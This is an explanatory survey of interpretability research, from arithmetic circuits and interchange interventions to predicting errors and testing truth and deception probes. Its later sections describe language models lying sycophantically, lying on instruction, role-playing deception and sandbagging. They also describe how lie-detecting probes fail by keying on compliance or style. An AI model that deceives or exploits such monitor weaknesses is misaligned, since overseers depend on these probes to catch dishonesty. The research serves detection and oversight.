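To find the parts of the network that matter, they ran the model on this prompt but replaced one part's activations with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". The more this moved the output from 158 towards 38, the more important the part was. A few attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position. There the later MLP layers, which process each position separately, raise the score of the right answer. Researchers call such a set of parts a circuit.

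They then tested whether the circuit is enough on its own by substituting average activations for everything outside it. Let s be the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

F = (s_circuit − s_none) / (s_full − s_none),

where s_full comes from the intact model and s_none from a model with average activations everywhere. F averaged 0.96 over the four basic operations. This doesn't mean that 96% of the answers were right, because an answer that narrowly loses still has an s close to 1. The test also included only prompts that the intact model answered correctly.

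In each of the 16 later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough to keep faithfulness high. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt. One neuron was most active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to simpler patterns, such as an even first number. The team listed the kinds of pattern they saw and used a program to check each neuron against the list. At a threshold of 60% overlap, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one pattern.

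Several neurons together produce the answer to an arithmetic problem, and no single neuron computes it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". As a simplified example, suppose four neurons respond to "226 − 68 =". One supports results from 150 to 180, another results from 140 to 165, a third even results, and the fourth results ending in 3 or 8. Each supports many numbers, but 158 is the only one that all four support.

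They checked the account with two ablations, experiments that switch off neurons. In the first, they switched off every neuron of one heuristic type. Accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, a larger drop than on prompts that did not fit it. It did not fall further because other heuristics still supported the right answer. In the second, they took each prompt separately and switched off the neurons whose patterns it matched. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics the prompt did not match. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

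### Why the matching rules do not locate the errors

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a model's errors occur on prompts that too few heuristic neurons cover. They compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, and the ones it got wrong had more matching neurons on average. An evaluator can read each neuron's range from its activations, but treating a low count of matching neurons as a sign of error would have misled her on these prompts.

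They also added up how much the heuristic neurons raised the score of the right answer. This total was slightly higher for prompts the model got right. The neurons seem to fail by giving the right answer too little support, either because they stay inactive on a prompt that fits their pattern or because they raise the answer's score only weakly. But the difference and the sample were both small, so the total would be a poor predictor for a single prompt. It also leaves out support for wrong answers. In the simplified example, the model would get 226 − 68 wrong if other neurons raised the score of 168 above that of 158, however strong the support for 158.

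Even when a network is simple enough to read in full, running it may be the surest way to find its failures. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines small networks built so that people can translate them into code. One of them had to count how often each symbol occurs in a string of up to seven. It was right on all but 42 of the 335,922 legal inputs. The failures were 36 of the 216 inputs in which some symbol occurs six times, and all 6 in which one occurs seven times. They are easy to describe, but a random sample of 10,000 inputs would have had more than a one-in-four chance of missing all of them. The study found them by running the network on every legal input, which is impossible for a general-purpose language model.

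### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

The heuristic neurons were identified using prompts written in symbols. If a neuron's pattern holds only for symbols, its measured range is little help in predicting how the model handles a word problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compares symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. Its multiplication results show that the format clearly affects accuracy.

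| Model | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Switching off these shared neurons quickly destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

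Naganna and colleagues then took problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but failed when they were written in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share a circuit, and that failures come from the state of that circuit rather than from a separate circuit.

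The experiment gives better evidence for the shared circuit than for the cause of the failures. The neurons are late in the network, where they write the answer, so copying them from a successful run also copies much of the right answer. The correction would work equally well if the failed run had gone wrong earlier, for instance because the attention heads delivered the wrong numbers. Naganna and colleagues leave those attention heads to future work.

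The neurons' patterns also carried over only partly between formats. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, ranging from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. Partial agreement was much higher, and the overlap between two formats averaged 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. A heuristic identified for a neuron on problems written in symbols is therefore a reasonable guess for the same neuron on word problems, but an evaluator would still have to check it.

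### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. It can test much more specific explanations than "these neurons matter". Each of these more specific explanations consists of a small program with named variables and a claim about which activations hold each variable.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a program with four yes-or-no inputs. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, then outputs "yes" if the two checks agree. On the input yes, yes, yes, no, the first check passes and the second fails, so the output is "no". On the input no, no, no, no, both checks pass. Suppose a researcher claims that a group of units in a network holds the result of the second check. If she copies the values of those units from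 the second run into the first, the output should change from "no" to "yes". If it doesn't, the claim is wrong for that pair of inputs.

A variable needn't occupy its own units, because a network can spread it over many. Distributed alignment search, a common method, looks for directions in the space of activations instead. It replaces the activations r_base of the first run with

r_new = (I − P)·r_base + P·r_source,

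where I leaves its input unchanged and P keeps only the part that lies along the chosen directions. The result has the source run's values along those directions and the base run's values everywhere else. The search adjusts the directions until the swaps produce the outputs that the explanation predicts as often as possible.

Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction. It is an average, so it depends on which inputs and which swaps the researcher chooses. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that swapping a tenth of an explanation's variables at a time is a much milder test than swapping half of them. He also gives the number of random tests needed to estimate such a score to within ±ε with an error probability of δ:

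n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, the formula gives 738 swaps. It holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance instead of stopping as soon as the score looks good.

Even when measured precisely, an intermediate score, such as an interchange accuracy of 78%, could mean that the explanation is slightly wrong for all inputs, or exactly right for some and useless for others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found this problem in a small language model that adds three numbers. In the early layers the three numbers were still separate, and by the last layer only the full sum remained. In between, no informative explanation fitted all inputs, so the researchers assigned different inputs to different explanations and left some with none. Covering more inputs lowered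 interchange accuracy. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without the share of inputs it covers, because an explanation that makes no claim about a network's internal steps can't be wrong about them.

### Mapping where an explanation holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn this idea into a procedure for finding a faithful region, the set of inputs on which an explanation passes intervention tests. (They are a different team from those behind the two-signal model and the car-wash tests.) The procedure works as follows:

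1. Choose a task the model performs well, and keep only the inputs it answers correctly.
2. Choose a variable from the explanation and find activations that seem to hold it, for example with distributed alignment search.
3. Swap those activations between pairs of inputs. Link two inputs if the explanation predicts the output correctly in both directions.
4. Look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Finding the largest such group exactly is too slow, so a program grows groups from the ten inputs with the most links and keeps the largest.
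5. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

Their toy task shows how this works. A small language model reads six symbols and has to output the truth value of

y = (a AND b) OR c,

where a and b are each true if a certain pair of symbols differs, and c is true if a third pair matches. Each condition is true half the time, and the model reaches 99.7% accuracy. The researchers begin with the crude hypothesis that the activations at one early site already hold the final answer, y. Interchange accuracy there is about 78%.

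The site actually holds c. After a swap, the network combines the source input's c with the base input's (a AND b), whereas under the hypothesis the output would be the source input's y. The table shows four swaps in which c is false for the base input.

| Source: a AND b | Source: c | Base: a AND b | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | True | True |
| True | False | False | True | False |
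| False | False | True | False | True |
| True | False | True | True | True |

The prediction can fail only when the two inputs differ in (a AND b). In half of the swaps, the source's c is true, so both outputs are true. In the other half, the outputs match only if (a AND b) has the same value in both inputs, which happens in 10 of 16 cases. The expected interchange accuracy is therefore ½ + ½ · 10/16, or 81%, which is close to the team's measured 78% and so accounts for the score.

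Two inputs with the same value of (a AND b) are always linked, while two with different values are linked only if c is true for both. The largest dense group should therefore be the inputs for which (a AND b) is false, three quarters of the total. The procedure found essentially this group. Its inputs share a simple property, which suggests adding (a AND b) to the explanation as a separate variable. Repeating the procedure on that variable separated a from b. The result also shows that the model uses (a AND b) OR c rather than (a OR c) AND (b OR c), which would give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

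### Positions in a list and languages of cities

The other two tests used general-purpose language models. In the first, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", then answered a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model uses the statement's position in the list to find the answer. Only 24% of pairs were linked. Most inputs in the dense group were questions about statements 0, 1, 2 and 9 (counting from zero), while most of the remaining inputs were questions about statements 3 to 8. The position explanation therefore holds at the ends of the list but fails in the middle.

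Li and colleagues then trained two classifiers to recognise new inputs from the group. One received only the statement's position, and interchange accuracy was 90% among the inputs it assigned to the group. The other received features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Interchange accuracy was 98% among the inputs this classifier assigned to the group. These figures measure how well the explanation holds within each predicted group, not how often the classifiers were right.

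The second test looked for activations in Llama-3.1-8B that hold a city's main language separately from its country or time zone. Interchange accuracy was only 14.3%, but the procedure found two dense groups of cities, one mostly English-speaking and the other mostly Spanish-speaking, each with an interchange accuracy of about 98%.

This 98% is weaker evidence than the result for positions. Under the explanation, swapping the language of two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap of activations unrelated to language would also pass the test. In the position test, a swap between statements 0 and 9 has to change the answer in the predicted way. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the activations separate a few large language groups and do not represent language in general. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting interchange accuracy separately for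 swaps that should change the output.

### A faithful region is not a validity range

The explanation stops describing the model at the boundary between statements 2 and 3. This boundary doesn't show where the model starts to make errors, because the procedure discards every wrong answer in its first step. The model answered over 98% of the questions about the list correctly, including those about the middle, so it must have another, usually reliable way to find the middle statements.

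A faithful region can also include the inputs where a shortcut fails worst. Suppose a researcher claims that certain activations of the cow classifier represent the background and that the output depends on them. Swapping those activations between any two photographs would confirm this, so the faithful region would include every photograph, even those of cows on sand that the classifier gets wrong. (She would have to skip the first step of the procedure to see those photographs.) Even with a perfectly faithful explanation of which cue the model uses, she would still have to work out where that cue stops matching the presence of a cow.

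Li and colleagues tested the classifiers for new inputs only on inputs from the same source. In a list of twenty, for example, the position classifier might assign statement 9 to the wrong group because it is no longer at the end. Li and colleagues also note that the method needs a starting hypothesis and that their experiments mostly tested one variable at a time.

### Predicting errors from internal variables

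Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of whether internal mechanisms can be used to predict errors, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They took tasks for which earlier research had identified at least part of the mechanism, changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer, and tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

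The researchers' main method, counterfactual simulation, predicts whether a model will answer a new prompt correctly, and it needs no examples of wrong answers. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and it is known to compute intermediate variables that compare the price with each bound. The researchers take the activations that hold such a variable on the new prompt and copy them into several prompts that the model has already answered correctly. If the outputs change as the variable implies in all of these prompts, the model is probably using its usual mechanism on the new prompt, and the method predicts a right answer. If the outputs are erratic, it predicts an error.

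The table compares it with two alternatives on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The confidence score uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and the table shows the best of four versions. The linear probe predicts correctness from activations at the end of the prompt. The last three columns give AUROC.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Linear probe | Counterfactual simulation |
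|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, new currency symbol | 96% to 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Tracking names, another language | 98% to 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 90% to 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 65% to 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following instructions, longer prompt | 97% to 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

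Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 changed settings. The probe for price ranges itself worked well only in a limited range of conditions, with an AUROC of 0.955 on ordinary prompts and 0.627 once the currency symbol changed. On ordinary prompts, the new method had no general advantage. Its AUROC on the multiple-choice exam was 0.785, compared with 0.810 for confidence, probably because the questions cover many subjects and share little mechanism beyond the format.

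These results are the best evidence that knowledge of a mechanism helps to predict errors under a known kind of change. However, Huang and colleagues tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, while in use most answers are right. With the new currency symbol, 9% of answers are wrong. If a threshold caught 80% of these and also flagged 20% of the right answers, only 28% of the flagged answers would be wrong. The method also has to run the model several times on each new prompt, so it flags individual answers and doesn't map a failure region in advance.

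Activations with higher interchange accuracy generally predicted errors better, but some in early layers passed the interchange tests and predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes the variables those activations represent, whether or not its final answer is right.

Shortcuts raise a more serious difficulty. In its basic form, the method checks whether a variable reproduces the model's own answer in other contexts. Suppose a classifier has an internal variable for the animal but sets it from the background. A camel on grass then sets the variable clearly to "cow". Copying that value into other runs produces "cow" every time, which matches the model's answer, so the method predicts that the answer is right. The method can detect errors that occur because the usual mechanism breaks down, but it would probably miss an error that occurs because the mechanism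 works as usual on a misleading cue. The researchers changed prompts in ways unrelated to the task and did not test cues that pointed to a wrong answer.

### Explanations that diverge from the model

Like a learned shortcut, an explanation that matches a model's behaviour on the inputs researchers studied may fail on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by building the simplified models that explanations often rely on and running them on new kinds of input.

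Researchers trained small networks on strings of nested brackets with 20 bracket types. The network has to predict which type of bracket closes next, so it must find the most recent bracket that is still open. It appears to compute the nesting depth at each position, then look back for the latest open bracket at the same depth. Training strings were nested at most 10 brackets deep. The trained networks were almost perfect on new arrangements and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

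Researchers often study a network by reducing its activations to the few directions along which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues did this to the activations that determine which parts of the input the network attends to. With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. The original also handled new arrangements almost perfectly, but there the simplified network often disagreed with it, so an evaluator who relied on the simplified network would have predicted failures that did not occur.

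Another simplification, in which the team made the model attend only to the highest-scoring position instead of several, had the opposite effect. This version matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so an evaluator relying on it would have expected too few errors from the original.

They also found gaps in larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these networks on Java functions and tested them on more deeply nested code and on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger when a prediction required using one feature precisely than when many nearby clues pointed to the same answer.

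*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Let A be a rare region of inputs where a simplified explanation disagrees with the model, and let α be its share of the original data. If the new data consists of the original mixture with weight 1 − λ and inputs from A with weight λ, and the explanation is wrong throughout A and right elsewhere, the rate of disagreement rises from α to

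(1 − λ)·α + λ.

With α at 1% and λ at 20%, it rises from 1% to 20.8%, even though the model hasn't changed. As with a shortcut, more data from the original source would not reveal the problem, so the researcher needs inputs on which the explanation and its alternatives predict different outputs.

### Predicting which rewrites break an answer

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, predict errors without explaining the mechanism in detail. They rewrote 500 multiple-choice questions in six ways meant to preserve the answer, such as adding irrelevant information. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly, but it answered 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions (8%) incorrectly.

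Their predictor combines three numbers. The margin is the right option's score on the original question minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong option. The displacement is the distance, at a chosen layer, between the activations on the original question and on its rewrite. The gain is the factor by which this distance grows or shrinks over the next few layers. The risk of error is higher when the margin is small, the displacement is large or the gain is large.

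The predictor's AUROC was 0.953 for Qwen3-32B and 0.910 for Gemma 4 31B on questions and kinds of rewrite it had not been trained on. The margin alone reached 0.869 for Qwen, so how close the original question was to failing accounts for much of the predictive power. The team used the same set of questions to choose the layers, which may have made these figures somewhat too high, but the predictor remained useful on separately written rewrites of questions from another test.

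The method can't yet monitor a model in use, because it needs the original version of each question as well as the rewrite, and the right answer to compute the margin. It could help an evaluator who has the original questions and the answers decide which rewrites to examine first.

Hu and colleagues also presented rewritten questions with the answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. A list of rewrites that break the model would therefore change with the order of the options, which is a reason to be cautious about describing failure regions by wording alone. An evaluator should vary such details before concluding that the wording caused the failure.

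### Detecting failures during a task

Internal signals can also reveal a failure while it is happening. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that reads internal features of the robot model π0.5. On 77 failed and 88 successful attempts, it caught 99% of the failures with 3% false alarms. It raised the alarm a median of 10 steps after the failure began. That could help an operator stop the robot, but an evaluator couldn't use it to learn beforehand which conditions cause failures.

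Some individual features are closely associated with the outcome. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) reports one feature in a robot model for which 29 of the 30 attempts with the strongest activation failed, and another for which 28 of the top 30 succeeded. These associations look strong partly because the researchers picked the most extreme features from a large set, so they need a fresh test, as do failures found by a search. Neither result shows that the feature causes the outcome.

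Failure detectors can also rely on shortcuts. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a measure based on the activations of language-model agents separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.787. A measure of how long the agent worked had an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing agents tended to work longer before giving up. On retail tasks, failing runs were slightly shorter, and the same measure scored 0.456, below chance. A detector trained only on airline runs could therefore learn to treat length as a sign of failure and do worse than chance on retail runs. The same risk applies to probes for truth and deception.

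## Cross-domain tests of truth and deception probes

Researchers train linear probes to detect truth or deception from a language model's activations on true and false statements, or on honest and deceptive answers. These probes can rely on shortcuts too. If every deceptive example came from a prompt that told the model to lie, a probe that detects the instruction will separate the examples as well as one that detects the lie. Researchers therefore also test probes on other domains, such as different subjects, prompts or kinds of deception.

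### How to read a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. Each cell gives the AUROC of the row's probe on the column's data. The diagonal cells are in-distribution results, and the others measure transfer.

An AUROC well below 0.5 means something different from one close to 0.5. Suppose a probe's score depends only on a yes-or-no cue that matches the label in a share q of the test cases, among positives and negatives alike. In a random pair of one positive and one negative, the cue matches both labels with probability q², and the positive then scores higher. It matches exactly one label with probability 2q(1 − q), which produces a tie and counts as half. The result is

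AUROC = q² + q(1 − q) = q.

In Li's two-signal model, q is (1 + ρ)/2, so it is 0.5 for a cue unrelated to the label and lower for a cue that usually points to the wrong label. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 has therefore found a strong signal whose relation to the label is reversed in the new domain. Chance is unlikely to produce such a score, since with 200 positives and 200 negatives, a probe that scores examples at random gets an AUROC between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of tests.

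Reversing the probe's output would turn an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, but it would also make the probe fail in its original domain, and an evaluator needs labelled cases to learn which domains are reversed. Averages can hide the problem, since AUROCs of 0.1 and 0.9 average to 0.5. AUROC also doesn't depend on a threshold, so it stays the same if all scores in a new domain rise by the same amount, but a monitor with a fixed threshold then raises more false alarms.

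In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. A probe that responds to whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way, because a negated statement is true when they don't. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds of statement well, but tests on plain statements alone would have given no reason to prefer those layers.

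High transfer scores can also mislead if the domains are too similar. *Rift* (2026) tests probes on a small language model's lies about geography, science and history, with 12 facts in each domain. It reports an AUROC of 1.0 for every transfer between domains, but notes that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the answers. If false answers differ in form from honest ones in the same way in all three subjects, a probe that detects this difference transfers perfectly.

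### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between more varied domains in Llama-3.3-70B. They used five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They also used two kinds of lying designed to be difficult for probes.

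For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. An example counts as a lie if the model switched from its own answer to the user's. In the matching honest example, the user favours the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate lies from honest answers by detecting agreement.

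In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so a true statement violates that expectation and counts as a lie.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | Above 0.95 |
| One kind of truth | The other kinds of truth | High |
| One kind of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
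| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | Close to the best single-domain probe |

The score of 0.28 is a reversal, partly because of the labels. A probe can do well on the inverted set by detecting true statements and classifying them as lies, but the same rule misclassifies ordinary true statements.

The labels also make the last row harder to interpret. A probe that detects literal truth can't succeed on both the ordinary and the inverted sets, yet the jointly trained probe does. Compliance with the prompt is one cue that would work on both. In most of the ordinary statements, the user asks for a fact, so a false claim fails to comply, while in the inverted set a true claim fails to comply. Joint training shows that one direction in the activations separates the labels in all these domains, but not that the direction represents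 truth.

### Explaining a boundary and forecasting one

Ying and colleagues looked for a measure of similarity between probes that would account for the transfer scores. The usual choice is the cosine of the angle between two probes' weight vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It accounted for the scores only moderately well, with an R² of 0.56. The alternative they propose, the Mahalanobis cosine, reached 0.98:

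cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)).

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the probes from the source and target domains, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. The formula gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 200 of them. The plain cosine gives the other directions equal weight, although they hardly affect any score.

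The plain cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine can disagree sharply, even in two dimensions. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 in one dimension and 0.01 in the other, and two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). The plain cosine is (1 − 100)/101, or −0.98, which makes the probes look like opposites. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, because the probes rank nearly all cases the same way.

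The Mahalanobis cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, since its numerator is the covariance of those scores and the terms under the square roots are their variances. If the target probe is nearly perfect, correlation with its scores is almost the same as correlation with the labels, so the close fit to AUROC is unsurprising.

Computing the measure requires w_B, a probe trained on labelled examples from the target domain, and anyone who has those labels can compute the AUROC directly. An evaluator can therefore use the measure to explain a known boundary, but not to predict one in an unlabelled domain. Without labels, an evaluator could still correlate the target-domain scores of two probes trained on different source domains. A correlation near zero would suggest that at least one probe fails in the target domain, but a high correlation could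 mean that both rely on the same misleading cue.

### How post-training moved the boundary

Ying and colleagues compared base language models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to act as chat assistants. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for Llama-70B and 0.59 for Llama-8B. The further training had moved sycophantic lying away from the other domains, but transfer was already weak before it.

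In Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more strongly, so the measured boundary depends partly on how one fits the probe. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Their comparison doesn't test this, since post-training could cause the sycophancy and the change in activations separately. Developers still have reason to retest a probe whenever they train the model further, because the range where the probe is valid may have changed.

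### Detecting the instruction to lie

Most deception datasets use prompts that ask for deception. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) examines what probes learn from such data, using Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. One dataset contains factual questions with an instruction to answer honestly or falsely. The others contain role-played deception and answers that contradict the model's estimated belief. The transfer matrix for the largest model is below.

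| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Kumar concludes that the kinds of deception occupy separate regions of the activations, increasingly so in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the transfer scores from instructed lies to contradicted beliefs were 0.22, 0.22, 0.75 and 0.15, so the trend with size is uneven. Separate regions would also explain scores near 0.5, but scores of 0.15 and 0.22 show a shared signal with its sign reversed.

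Each probe used the layer that worked best in its own domain, so Kumar also tested whether mismatched layers caused the failures and found that they did not. That analysis is hard to rely on because it gives an average of 0.602 for the largest model's original transfer scores, but the six cells in the matrix average 0.418.

The dataset of instructed lies helps show what the probe detects, because the models often failed to lie. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers still contained the correct answer. In the largest model, the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on successful lies and 0.998 on failed ones, which means that almost all the failed lies scored above the honest answers. Kumar identified successful lies crudely, by checking for the exact wording of the correct answer (so "World War II" did not count as "WWII"), but sorting errors can't explain why the failed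 lies scored so high. The probe was therefore detecting the deceptive instruction, or some state that the instruction produces, whether or not the answer was false. Kumar notes that it might still be useful as a monitor of intent.

### Changes of writing style

Kumar also added instructions such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate" to the honest and deceptive prompts. Without any style instruction, the probes were almost perfect. Across eight styles, the average AUROC was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar attributes the difference to the larger model following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the stylistic cues the probes had learned.

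Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data appeared to solve the problem. On the four styles left out of training, the average was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the fragility.

For the larger model, however, the choice of layer accounts for more of the recovery. The original test used layer 27, and the test with added styles used layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without the added styles already scored 0.921 on the same four unseen styles, so the varied training added only 0.062. The prompts in every style still told the model to answer honestly or falsely, so the recovery shows that a probe can recognise this difference across styles, which isn't the same as recognising a lie.

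### Crossed tests for lie detectors

A crossed test can separate truth from a suspected cue more directly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests for three cues. In the compliance test, the model has to answer a sum in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer, "(13)", breaks this formatting rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, which raises the probability the model assigns to them. In the third test, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief but has no instruction to express it.

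The researchers also had the model play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A false answer given in character counts as a lie if the model contradicts it when acting as its default assistant. In the easier version, true answers come from the assistant and false ones from the character, so the system prompt alone reveals the label. In the harder version, both answers follow the character's prompt.

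The table compares the team's new probe with five earlier ones, which are described by their training data. All results are for Llama-3.3-70B, and a higher score means the probe was better at ranking true answers above false ones.

| Training data | Characters, separate prompts | Characters, same prompt | Likelihood reversed | Character's belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
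| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
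| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Eight of the nine earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 when compliance and truth conflicted. Scores below 0.5 mean that these probes mostly ranked compliant falsehoods above non-compliant truths. The ninth scored 0.956, but its direction was reversed on other tests, so the high score is not evidence of robustness.

The new probe's training data includes questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. The model gave the wrong answer more than 99% of the probability shared between the two options, so the right answer was both non-compliant and unlikely. The researchers labelled answers by factual correctness, so the probe could not use compliance or likelihood as a substitute for truth on these examples. Its perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests therefore show mainly that the training worked as designed.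 Its score of 0.976 on characters is better evidence of generalisation, because the training data contains no such characters.

A probe can pass all three tests and still rely on other cues. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. Some other cue must have reversed in that case. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that their own probe has undiscovered weaknesses too.

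### Selecting components that transfer

Varying a cue independently of the label in the training data requires knowing what the cue is. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, instead tried to restrict what information a probe can use. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

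Yoo and Skapars first broke the activations down into principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and kept the top 100. Probes trained on the target data within these components had AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.950, so the components contained the needed information. They then looked for a smaller set on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer. A language model described the contrast between the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, and rated how likely that contrast was to hold in other domains. They kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs.

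| Target domain | All activations | Selected by description | Selected with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column comes from a search that repeatedly added whichever component most improved the score on labelled target examples. It shows how much improvement was possible, but the search can't be used on an unlabelled domain. Selection by description recovered 78% of that improvement for the insider trading report and 25% for sandbagging. On the remaining insider trading set, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room to improve.

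Two simpler selection rules worked less well. Choosing the components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than using all of them, which suggests that the probe relied on cues specific to role-play. Choosing the components that mattered most to a probe trained on the target data gave below-chance transfer on sandbagging. A component can separate the target classes well and still hurt transfer if it relates to deception differently in the source domain.

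The method is promising because it needs no target labels. But the evidence comes from one model and one source domain, and nobody has intervened on the selected components to check whether the descriptions of what they represent are accurate.

### Does a general truth direction exist?

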